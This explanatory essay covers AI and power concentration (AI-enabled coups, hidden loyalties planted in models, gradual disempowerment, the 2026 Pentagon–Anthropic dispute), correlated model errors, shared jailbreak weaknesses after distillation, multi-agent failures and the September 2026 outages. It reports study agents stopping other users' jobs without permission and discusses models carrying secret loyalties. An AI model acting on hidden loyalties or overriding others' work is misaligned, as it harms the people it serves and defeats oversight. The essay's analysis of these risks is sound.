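Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can deliberately lose paperwork. Some political scientists describe a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer joins only if enough others seem likely to.

Each time a fully obedient AI system takes over a commander's job, there is one fewer person who might refuse to join a plot. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, and each has an 80% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is about 11%. If fully obedient AI systems take over seven of the jobs, only three people need to agree, and the chance rises to about 51%. The difference could be smaller in practice, because real commanders watch one another and do not decide independently.

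*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that would make a coup more likely. An institution's leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model that other people trust. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the AI capabilities that a coup requires.

Autocrats have a further reason to want obedient AI. A general who wins wars is also well placed to overthrow the ruler, so autocrats tend to promote loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains how AI might help them avoid this problem, either by monitoring subordinates more closely, for instance by flagging a change in an official's spending or meetings, or by replacing them.

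Gunitsky doubts that this will go well, and Anastasopoulos and Lian (*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, 2026) also see inherent weaknesses in AI as a tool of repression. One difficulty is that a ruler who replaces officers with software has to trust the people who train and maintain it. A hidden loyalty in a model may be harder to discover than a general's disloyalty, because a general has to talk to other plotters.

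### Citizens the state no longer needs

Citizens could also lose power without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests fairly well mainly because they needed people to function. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist taxes and consumers can shop elsewhere. As AI replaces people in more roles, these forms of pressure weaken, even if people keep the right to vote.

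AI could shift political power from workers to AI companies by changing where tax revenue comes from. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, with $70 billion from wages and $30 billion from company profits. If a tenth of the workforce stops work, the government loses up to $7 billion. If AI did most of the work, so that wages brought in $10 billion and profits $90 billion, the same strike would cost the government up to $1 billion. But if one AI company paid a third of the tax on profits and threatened to move abroad, the government could lose $30 billion, so it would have a strong reason to listen to the company instead of the workers. The LessWrong post compares such a government to those of oil states, which can live on oil revenue and often have poor political records.

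Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens who see their influence declining may still be unable to stop it by voting, because the pressures behind the decline reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on influencing policy and public opinion, and those that keep employing people lose out to competitors that don't. The researchers think the loss of influence could become impossible to reverse, even if AI improves gradually and no system tries to seize power.

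This argument probably puts too much weight on economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies compete hard for their votes. Good AI advisers could also warn people where a policy is leading, although a warning helps less if a country or company would fall behind its competitors by acting on it alone. AI might even give voters more power. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) suggests that people could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise.

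Retired people have political influence even though they no longer work, because elections decide who governs. Elections depend on officials who count the votes honestly and soldiers who accept the result. The decline of citizens' economic leverage is therefore most dangerous where rulers have also replaced officials and soldiers who could refuse their orders with AI.

### Who would end up in control

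The most detailed attempt to quantify these dangers is *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer nonplus in the newsletter of the research group Forethought. nonplus gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century. It also assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Solving it would prevent AI from seizing power for itself but would also give a would-be dictator a reliably obedient workforce.

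The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives and is aligned, so it is not the overall chance that a small group takes control. Someone who gave superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of being aligned if it does, would multiply the three figures and get about 9%. They would then add the chance that a small group takes control in another way, such as with AI that is powerful but not superintelligent.

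Heads of government account for most of the 23%. Two routes contribute the most: an autocratic state could pull ahead of democratic ones in AI, or a democracy's elected leader could join forces with a leading AI company. In the second route, each partner can remove the other's main obstacle, since the company can supply AI workers that never refuse an order and the leader can keep the government from stopping the company.

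Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus reasons that the company's own government is an obstacle, because officials can see the company's power growing and are strong enough to intervene.

All these figures rest on personal judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs were also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a question into steps can make the reasoning clearer without making the answer more reliable. If a plot has to succeed at four steps, each with a 50% chance, it succeeds about 6% of the time. If the chance at each step is 60% instead, the result roughly doubles to 13%, and few people could justify choosing one figure over the other. The order of the routes is probably more informative than the percentages.

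Cotra and nonplus disagree less than they seem to. Cotra describes what a company could do after gaining a huge lead, while nonplus thinks the government would probably intervene first. Whether it would depends largely on officials noticing in time. They can see a company's revenue and data centres, but they know little about its internal models. If a company's most important advantage is a model it uses only internally, the 8% estimate may be too low.

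Governments could also take over an AI company rather than just stop it. In a comment on Cotra's article, a reader called Linch considers partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then decide whose instructions the best models follow and when the public gets access to them. Nationalisation would remove the danger from the company but increase the danger from the head of government.

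### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US government and the AI developer Anthropic disputed who decides how the military may use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

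MeriTalk reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company's technology a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In late March, a judge in California blocked the wider government ban. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to pause the Pentagon's designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court nonetheless accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". Anthropic could therefore still work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their work for the Pentagon.

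The final rulings of the two courts also went different ways.

| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish a critic | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

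Both rulings can stand because the 2018 law defines supply chain risk more broadly than the law the California court applied. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute how the California court had applied the narrower definition. But the courts took very different views of the government's motives. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her observation that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

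The Pentagon has a reasonable case that a private company was limiting the state. Anthropic, which nobody elected, wanted to rule out some military uses that the law allows. Under Secretary Emil Michael also pointed to the company's ability to change a model's weights and safeguards. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic said that the episode seemed to be a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch". The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. The majority saw no need to find that Anthropic had a bad motive.

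It is just as reasonable to see the dispute as a state coercing a company. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could have simply declined its terms and bought from a competitor, but it also barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

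On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon's designation remains in force.

The dispute supports nonplus's view that states can stop companies. The order to remove Anthropic's products came only eight days after its refusal. But the government could act so quickly because it had other suppliers. In June, Cotra described ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, yet the Pentagon still allowed itself six months to switch. A government that relied on one much better model would have had a harder choice. The designation also didn't ruin Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November.

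The same events are less reassuring for anyone worried about heads of government. After a company objected to helping with mass surveillance, the government removed it from the military's supply chain, and a competitor with fewer objections could take its place.

### Checks on companies and on rulers

Keeping several companies equally capable would prevent any one of them from becoming indispensable. But Cotra notes that a closer race leaves developers less time to make their models safe, and that governments would find it hard to maintain this balance.

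Cotra would instead require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that none could keep the most powerful AI for itself. The rule would need a limit on price, or a company could comply by offering its model for a billion dollars. The rule could also put dangerous capabilities on the market sooner. A company might add safeguards to the version it sells, but its internal version would then still be more useful than the one its customers have.

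Cotra also proposes that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them to do something else. Both rules need an independent body to check that companies comply, but today's assessors work inside companies on terms the companies largely set.

A model that obeyed the law should refuse to help with a coup. But requiring models to obey the law would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was about uses that the government considered lawful. A ruler who controls the legislature could also legalise an action before ordering the model to carry it out.

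Checks on governments therefore can't rely only on the model. The LessWrong post proposes requiring several people to authorise important actions, and using audits to expose any attempt to seize power. For example, a president might need approval from a court and from leaders of both parties to send armed drones into a city. This works only if the approvers are really independent and have time to think. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, whom Qureshi quotes, doubts that checks developed over centuries of human decision-making will carry over to AI that works much faster.

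It also matters who receives audits and incident reports. In October, the US government's new Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Michael may do this fairly, but he wrote the case against Anthropic, and other AI companies may hesitate to report embarrassing failures as a result. A body that does not buy AI for the military would be a better choice.

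In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar is somewhat hopeful because most powerful people would also lose out if a tiny group took control. Generals, judges, legislators and the heads of rival companies have reason to resist, but they would have to act before AI replaced the soldiers and officials whose help they would need.

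## Why different AI systems make the same mistakes

Rival companies train their AI models on similar data with similar methods, so the models often make the same mistakes. A government that buys from several companies is still harder for any one of them to pressure, and a hospital with a second supplier can carry on when the first withdraws. But a second model protects them from errors only if it doesn't make the same ones as the first.

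How often two systems fail on the same case depends on how often each fails and how closely their failures go together. Suppose each fails with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both fail is then

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that two unrelated systems both fail, and the second is what the correlation adds. If p is 0.01 and ρ is 0.3, both systems fail 0.307% of the time, about 31 times the 0.01% for unrelated systems.

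In the hospital example, the faulty model left a drug off 300 of a country's 30,000 medication lists each day. Suppose a second model, which also gets one list in a hundred wrong, checks the first. If their errors are unrelated, both get the same list wrong about 3 times a day. With a correlation of 0.3, it happens 92 times a day. The second model is still useful, because it gets the other 208 of those 300 lists right, but it catches far fewer errors than its 99% accuracy suggests. When both models are wrong, staff may still notice a problem if each has left off a different drug, so the most dangerous errors are those where both give the same wrong answer.

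### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, one flaw in it can affect them all. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this "algorithmic monoculture" can also do harm under normal conditions.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

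Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to an employer. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire. It uses one of the standard models of imperfect ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 for the evaluators and by 2.2 for the algorithm.

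| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 61.9, although both would have got 62.1 if they had both used their own evaluators.

The loss arises when the second firm hires. If both firms use the same ranking, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, so neither firm hires the best candidate if the algorithm has wrongly ranked that person last. A separate evaluator might have spotted the best candidate. In this example, the firms miss the best candidate 12.4% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with separate evaluators.

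The effect is small and depends on the details. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time, both firms would be better off using it. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the loss is about 4%, and under another standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the maximum loss to society in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Correlated errors are a more serious concern where mistakes have serious consequences and people use one model to check another.

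### Measuring shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

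Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had different makers and designs. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

In a simulated labour market with real résumés and job descriptions, twenty firms were hiring for the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants. Using different models therefore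 prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, and some of the 20% who still got no interviews were probably unsuited to the job.

Variety mattered less when each firm had one job to fill. Firms then made the best hires with the newest model from each AI company, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. The newest models in the simulation dated from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to today's models.

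*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasts instead of exam answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it stayed almost the same after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. If n equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, they are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so these three models were equivalent to about 1.2.

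This probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measured an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had made a real prediction. Any surprising event also pushes everyone's errors in the same direction.

Spiro then tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, users' forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus moved towards the answers the models later gave. But the forecasts also moved towards the truth, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before the launch with the first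 ones after January 2023, when few people can have been relying on chatbots for forecasts. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who use AI every day.

Models can also share weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many different malicious inputs it took to make every model in a group produce harmful output. They repeated the count after training the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and again after adding outputs from Claude Opus 4.6.

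| | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, mostly from one family | 3.26 inputs | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 inputs | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Tests of one model at a time would miss much of this change. In a third group, of ten small models, the number of inputs needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the average model's resistance fell by only about 5%. The size of the effect varied a lot between groups and between teachers, so these figures can't predict how many inputs would break today's leading commercial models.

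### Where shared mistakes come from

Developers train most language models on large parts of the public internet, so a mistake common there can end up in all of them. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus users tended to be wrong about the same kinds of questions as the models, which suggests to Spiro that the models had learned human biases. But that comparison covers only five categories of question, and the resemblance disappeared in later data.

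Gaps in shared training data can also cause shared mistakes. Suppose one patient in 10,000 takes a rare combination of drugs, and several developers train their models on the same 10,000 records. There is a 37% chance that none of the records includes the combination, in which case every model may handle it badly. With 50,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by gaps in the training data from errors caused by chance events during training, such as the random numbers a model starts with. Training several models on the same data can help with chance errors, because the models may go wrong on different cases. If the data contains nothing about a case, only more data will help. Giving each model a separate part of the data would make their errors more independent, but each model would have less to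 learn from.

Similar designs and training methods also make models more alike. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer architecture, and developers commonly refine them by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, links models more directly. It is a cheap way to make a capable model, and it helps new developers compete. But the new models may inherit the original model's weaknesses, so adding suppliers this way may add little protection against shared flaws.

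### Hard questions or similar models?

Two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and two models always get them right, while each model gets 40% of the hard ones wrong. Each model then fails on 20% of the whole test. If their errors on the hard questions are unrelated, both fail on 8% of the test, twice the 4% (20% × 20%) expected if their errors were unrelated across the whole test. The correlation between their errors is 0.25, and it comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the questions.

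Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two sets of exam answers that Kim and colleagues used. After they accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

This does not prove that the models are independent. The researchers had to infer which questions were hard from the models' own mistakes, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. OpenAI's models hardly seemed correlated when analysed alone, but a correlation emerged as the researchers added models from other companies. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible definition of difficulty can explain away any correlation.

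Jo and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline for good reasons and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines. They still find evidence of monoculture in the set of mostly open-weight models, because these models fall into two groups that match developer and model family better than skill in particular subjects. In the other set, of mainly commercial models, they cannot tell whether the models are alike or the questions are hard.

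The number of lists that both models get wrong matters to a hospital whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a weakness, a model with different training may help. If some handwritten records are hard to read, the hospital would do better to send those to a pharmacist.

### The case for sharing

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan also helped develop the hiring model that made the problem well known.

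Shared hiring algorithms are often criticised because they can shut someone out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A shared algorithm may change who those ten are. If it ranks everyone from one ethnic group last, it could exclude the whole group. If it doesn't have that bias, separate algorithms could still exclude the group through an unlucky combination of choices. Discrimination may also be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in 90.

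They also don't think a shared algorithm necessarily gives people less control over their prospects. With separate algorithms, each further application is a new chance, which favours people who have the time and money to apply widely. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work if firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if the firms all used the same model.

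Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Firms that judge people separately know more between them than one algorithm of similar quality, and they are more likely to give an unusual candidate a chance and discover that the person is good. But a shared system can combine the separate judgements. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate scores. They did almost as well when each used its own scores, and worst when they shared an ordinary algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan concede that collecting everyone's judgements may not be worthwhile in practice.

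Their reply about exclusion works best where there is a fixed number of places to fill. They extend it to lending, since lenders have a limited amount to lend, but leave medicine and criminal justice to future research. A wrong medication list at one hospital doesn't free up a correct one for a patient elsewhere. They also don't examine the objection that a flaw or an attack could disable a shared system everywhere at once.

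Separate systems can also interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving a group of users with a team in which each user had their own agent, across 77 scenarios where the users had to share a limited resource. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another.

| What the users shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
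|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software fixes | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, where users placed a group order or made a joint booking, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did. In the group orders, agents often completed the purchase before reading one another's messages. Teams also failed for other reasons. When groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents from some other companies repeatedly stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission.

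Better rules closed much of the gap. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to delay urgent patients and to act on information from other callers, the Opus 5 team succeeded 95.3% of the time, better than the single agent without those instructions. But a different rule worked in each setting, and agents that meet on the open internet may have no one to set rules for them.

Each team ran on copies of a single model, so the experiment shows what is lost by dividing the work, not by using different models. Copies have the problems of separate agents without the protection of independent judgement. They can also interfere with one another by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that giving each copy a different number can help. Nine copies of OpenAI's Sol model completed an average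 of 7.25 jobs out of eight when given different numbers, compared with 6 when they received no numbers and 5.12 when they all received the same one. Different numbers also helped copies of Gemini, but not copies of Claude Haiku, which made the same choice every time.

### When variety is worth its cost

Using different models doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of failures. Suppose 60 hospitals use AI, and any model has a 1% chance of being unavailable on a given day. If all 60 use the same model, they all lose it on one day in 100. If half of them switch to a second, unrelated model, all 60 are without AI on only one day in 10,000, but one half is without it on about one day in 50. Either way, an average of 0.6 hospitals a day are affected.

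Using different models is therefore most valuable when many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread out. This is true of hospitals that can take one another's patients, and of traders who might all sell at the same moment if they used the same model. The benefit is smaller when the models' failures are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, all 60 hospitals lose their models on about one day in 326, and the correlation will be higher if both models run in the same data centre.

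Using different models does more harm than good when the second model is much worse and each error does its damage separately. If the first model gets 1% of lists wrong and the second gets 1.5% wrong, moving half the hospitals to the second adds 75 wrong lists every day. It may be better for all the hospitals to use the best model and keep the second as a tested fallback, or to have it check the lists where a mistake could kill. When agents have to share a calendar or a budget, a single coordinator or clear common rules will often help more than a greater variety of models, although a coordinator also needs a fallback.

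Different brand names are poor evidence that two models will fail on different cases. A hospital can test this by running both models on old records whose correct answers it knows. If each model gets 100 out of 10,000 records wrong, they should share about one error if their mistakes are independent, while 31 shared errors would mean a correlation of 0.3. The test can't predict the effect of future updates, so the hospital should repeat it whenever either model changes.

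## How one failure spreads to other systems

A hospital that uses two AI models can lose both on the same morning, even if the models get different records wrong. When one provider fails, its customers can overload the provider they switch to. If two systems depend on each other, a failure in one can bring down the other. A single fault can also set off a chain of others.

### Load, dependence and chains

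Suppose three AI providers can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 80. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each of those receives 120. If both can turn away the extra requests, they still answer 200 of the 240, but if the extra load crashes them both, all 240 requests fail.

If one of three equal providers fails, the other two can take over its work only if each provider normally runs at no more than two-thirds of its capacity. With ten providers the limit is nine-tenths, so a market with few providers needs more idle capacity for the same protection.

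Some of the extra load comes from customers who switch to a second supplier as a precaution against failure. If half of the failed provider's customers have a second supplier, each surviving provider gets 20 more requests and reaches exactly its capacity. If three-quarters have one, each gets 30 more and is overloaded. Having a second supplier makes each customer safer, but customers can't all switch at once unless providers keep enough spare capacity.

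Dependence between networks can do more damage than extra load. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models two networks with randomly placed links. Each node fails if the one node it depends on in the other network fails, or if it loses its connection to the main part of its own network. After some nodes in one network fail at random, failures pass back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

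The 2010 review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* describes how the failure of a single power station can spread through the servers that control the grid and black out more than half the system.

If nodes have k links on average, a single random network keeps a large connected part as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. For two interdependent networks, the threshold is about 2.4554/k.

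| Average links per node | Initial loss that breaks up a single network | Initial loss in one network that breaks up an interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 18% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% |
| 8 | 88% | 69% |

According to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), single networks break down gradually as the initial damage grows, while interdependent ones collapse abruptly once the damage passes a threshold. With four links per node, about 31% of each interdependent network still works just before that threshold, and practically nothing works just after it. A single network with the same initial damage would still have about 54% of its nodes connected.

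Hubs, which are nodes with very many links, help a single network survive random failures, because such failures seldom hit the few nodes that hold it together. Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs make interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, because a hub can depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

Real dependencies are neither random nor one-to-one, and engineers repair failures, so these thresholds can't predict when a power grid or a cloud service would fail. The model is more useful for comparing designs. If few enough nodes depend on the other network, the collapse becomes gradual again, which is a reason to give important sites their own backup power.

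A chain of failures can be described with one number, R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One initial failure causes R others, those cause R², and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. Cutting R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total to 5. If R is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and a chain can keep growing until it runs out of systems or someone stops it.

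A record of small incidents doesn't prove that R, the average number of further failures each failure directly causes, is low. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, 41% of initial failures cause no others even when R is 0.9. At that R, chains average 10 failures, including the initial one, but a few long chains account for most of the total.

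### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were down at once. Each has frequent outages, but it was unusual for all three to fail together (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco. They come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

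| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble began | About 13:23 | 13:30 | 14:43 |
| Trouble ended | 16:16 | 17:07 | 15:17 for the routing error, 16:55 on the status page |
| Affected services | Website, coding and office tools, and the connection for other companies' software | Website, apps, use on X, and the connection for other companies' software | Several parts of ChatGPT and of the coding tool Codex |
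| Company's explanation | An infrastructure issue | An outage at its Memphis computing centre | A routing error |

Anthropic's log is the most detailed. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of the log on an outage-tracking site, shows that Anthropic had identified the cause by 13:41 but took until 16:06 to deploy a fix. The log listed seven affected models, which were Mythos 5.1 and 5, Fable 5.1 and 5, and Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.6. By 15:25, only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 still had problems. The list, which Anthropic called exhaustive, included no Sonnet or Haiku models, so customers whose software could use those smaller models may have been able to keep working.

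Google's Gemini seems to have stayed mostly available. In *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, Tauschek mentions a rise in failed requests between about 14:45 and 15:15, but Google never confirmed an incident. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services showed no broad outage, and neither did Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic.

Ticong calculated that all three services were affected together for 93 minutes, from the start of ChatGPT's trouble to the end of Claude's. That figure may be too high, because OpenAI said that the routing error lasted 34 minutes. However, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows a status entry that stayed open from 14:58 to 16:55, with a remedy in place by 15:50. OpenAI also warned that some users might need to pair their phones with Codex again.

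None of the companies has published a common cause. There are three main explanations, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | The companies gave different explanations | Unrelated outages would rarely overlap for so long |
| A shared supplier | Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, and Anthropic rents computing from Grok's owner | Anthropic named no outside supplier, and no known link connects ChatGPT to Memphis |
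| Displaced traffic | ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, when users had had time to switch | Claude and Grok failed too close together, and OpenAI blamed routing |

Past downtime gives a rough idea of how likely the outages were to overlap by chance. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that over 90 days ChatGPT was down 0.36% of the time and Claude's website 0.6%. If their outages were unrelated and equally likely at any hour, both would be down together for about 2.8 minutes in 90 days. At that rate, 93 minutes of overlap would take about eight years to accumulate. If Grok is down 0.5% of the time, which is only a guess, 93 minutes with all three down would take more than 1,600 years.

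This exaggerates the case against coincidence, because outages cluster in working hours, when demand peaks and engineers change software. But even if all outages fell in the busiest quarter of the week, chance alone would take about a century to produce 93 minutes of overlap. It is more plausible that only ChatGPT's outage was unrelated. If ChatGPT had four two-hour outages every 90 days, the chance that one would overlap a given three-hour Claude outage is about 1%, or 4% if all outages fell in the busiest quarter of the week.

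The argument for a shared supplier rests on the Colossus data centres in Memphis. Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic is one of those partners. Willison (2026) quotes a securities filing in which SpaceX says Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in its Colossus and Colossus II data centres.

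Even so, Claude and Grok may not run in the same building. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX rented out the older centre after struggling to connect it to its other centres. A power or network fault could still have hit both sites. Claude also recovered 51 minutes before Grok, possibly because Anthropic moved work elsewhere or because the two outages had different causes.

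A fault in Memphis probably best explains the Claude and Grok outages. ChatGPT's outage is harder to explain because a routing error can happen without extra traffic. Extra traffic could still have made it worse or delayed recovery. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how many requests it received that morning. A jump before 14:43 would support the idea that users switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded it.

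### Counting disruptions

Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, has tried to measure whether AI services are failing more often. It analysed 3.72 million reports from American users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). The reports cover ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft.

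Ookla counted a day as a disruption day for a service when reports about that service exceeded ten times its daily median. The four AI services had a combined total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

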